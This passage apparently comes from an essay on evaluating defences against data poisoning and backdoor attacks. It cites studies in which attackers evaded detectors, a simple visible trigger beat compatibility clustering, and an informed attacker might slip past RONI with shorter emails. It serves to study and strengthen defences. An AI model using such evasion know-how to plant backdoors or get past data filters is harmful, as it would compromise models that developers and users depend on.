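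However, an attacker may not need to know the detector. In experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, a stealthy attacker got past most defences without knowing which one was in use, though the researchers accept that an attack designed for a specific defence could do more damage. Their attacker did know the training data, which many real attackers would not, but the dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed only a list of words.

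Testing only against sophisticated attacks is also unsafe. Abad and colleagues found that a defence can stop a difficult attack and fail against an easy one. One of their defences, compatibility clustering, let a simple visible trigger from 2017 succeed 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100. A good result against one clever attack doesn't guarantee protection against weaker ones, as a mathematical guarantee against the worst attacker would.

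*Phantom Transfer* includes a setting in which the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets. A real defender would know less, so a defence that fails in this setting has little chance of working in practice.

The most useful test reports results for several levels of attacker knowledge, along with what an attacker would need to reach each level. RONI caught every dictionary attack by an attacker who didn't know about RONI, but one who did might get through by sending more and shorter emails. An organisation whose most serious threat is a rival bidder might reasonably accept that risk. A developer whose model runs commands on millions of computers has to plan for the better-informed attacker, because a single attacker could work out the method and sell it to the others.
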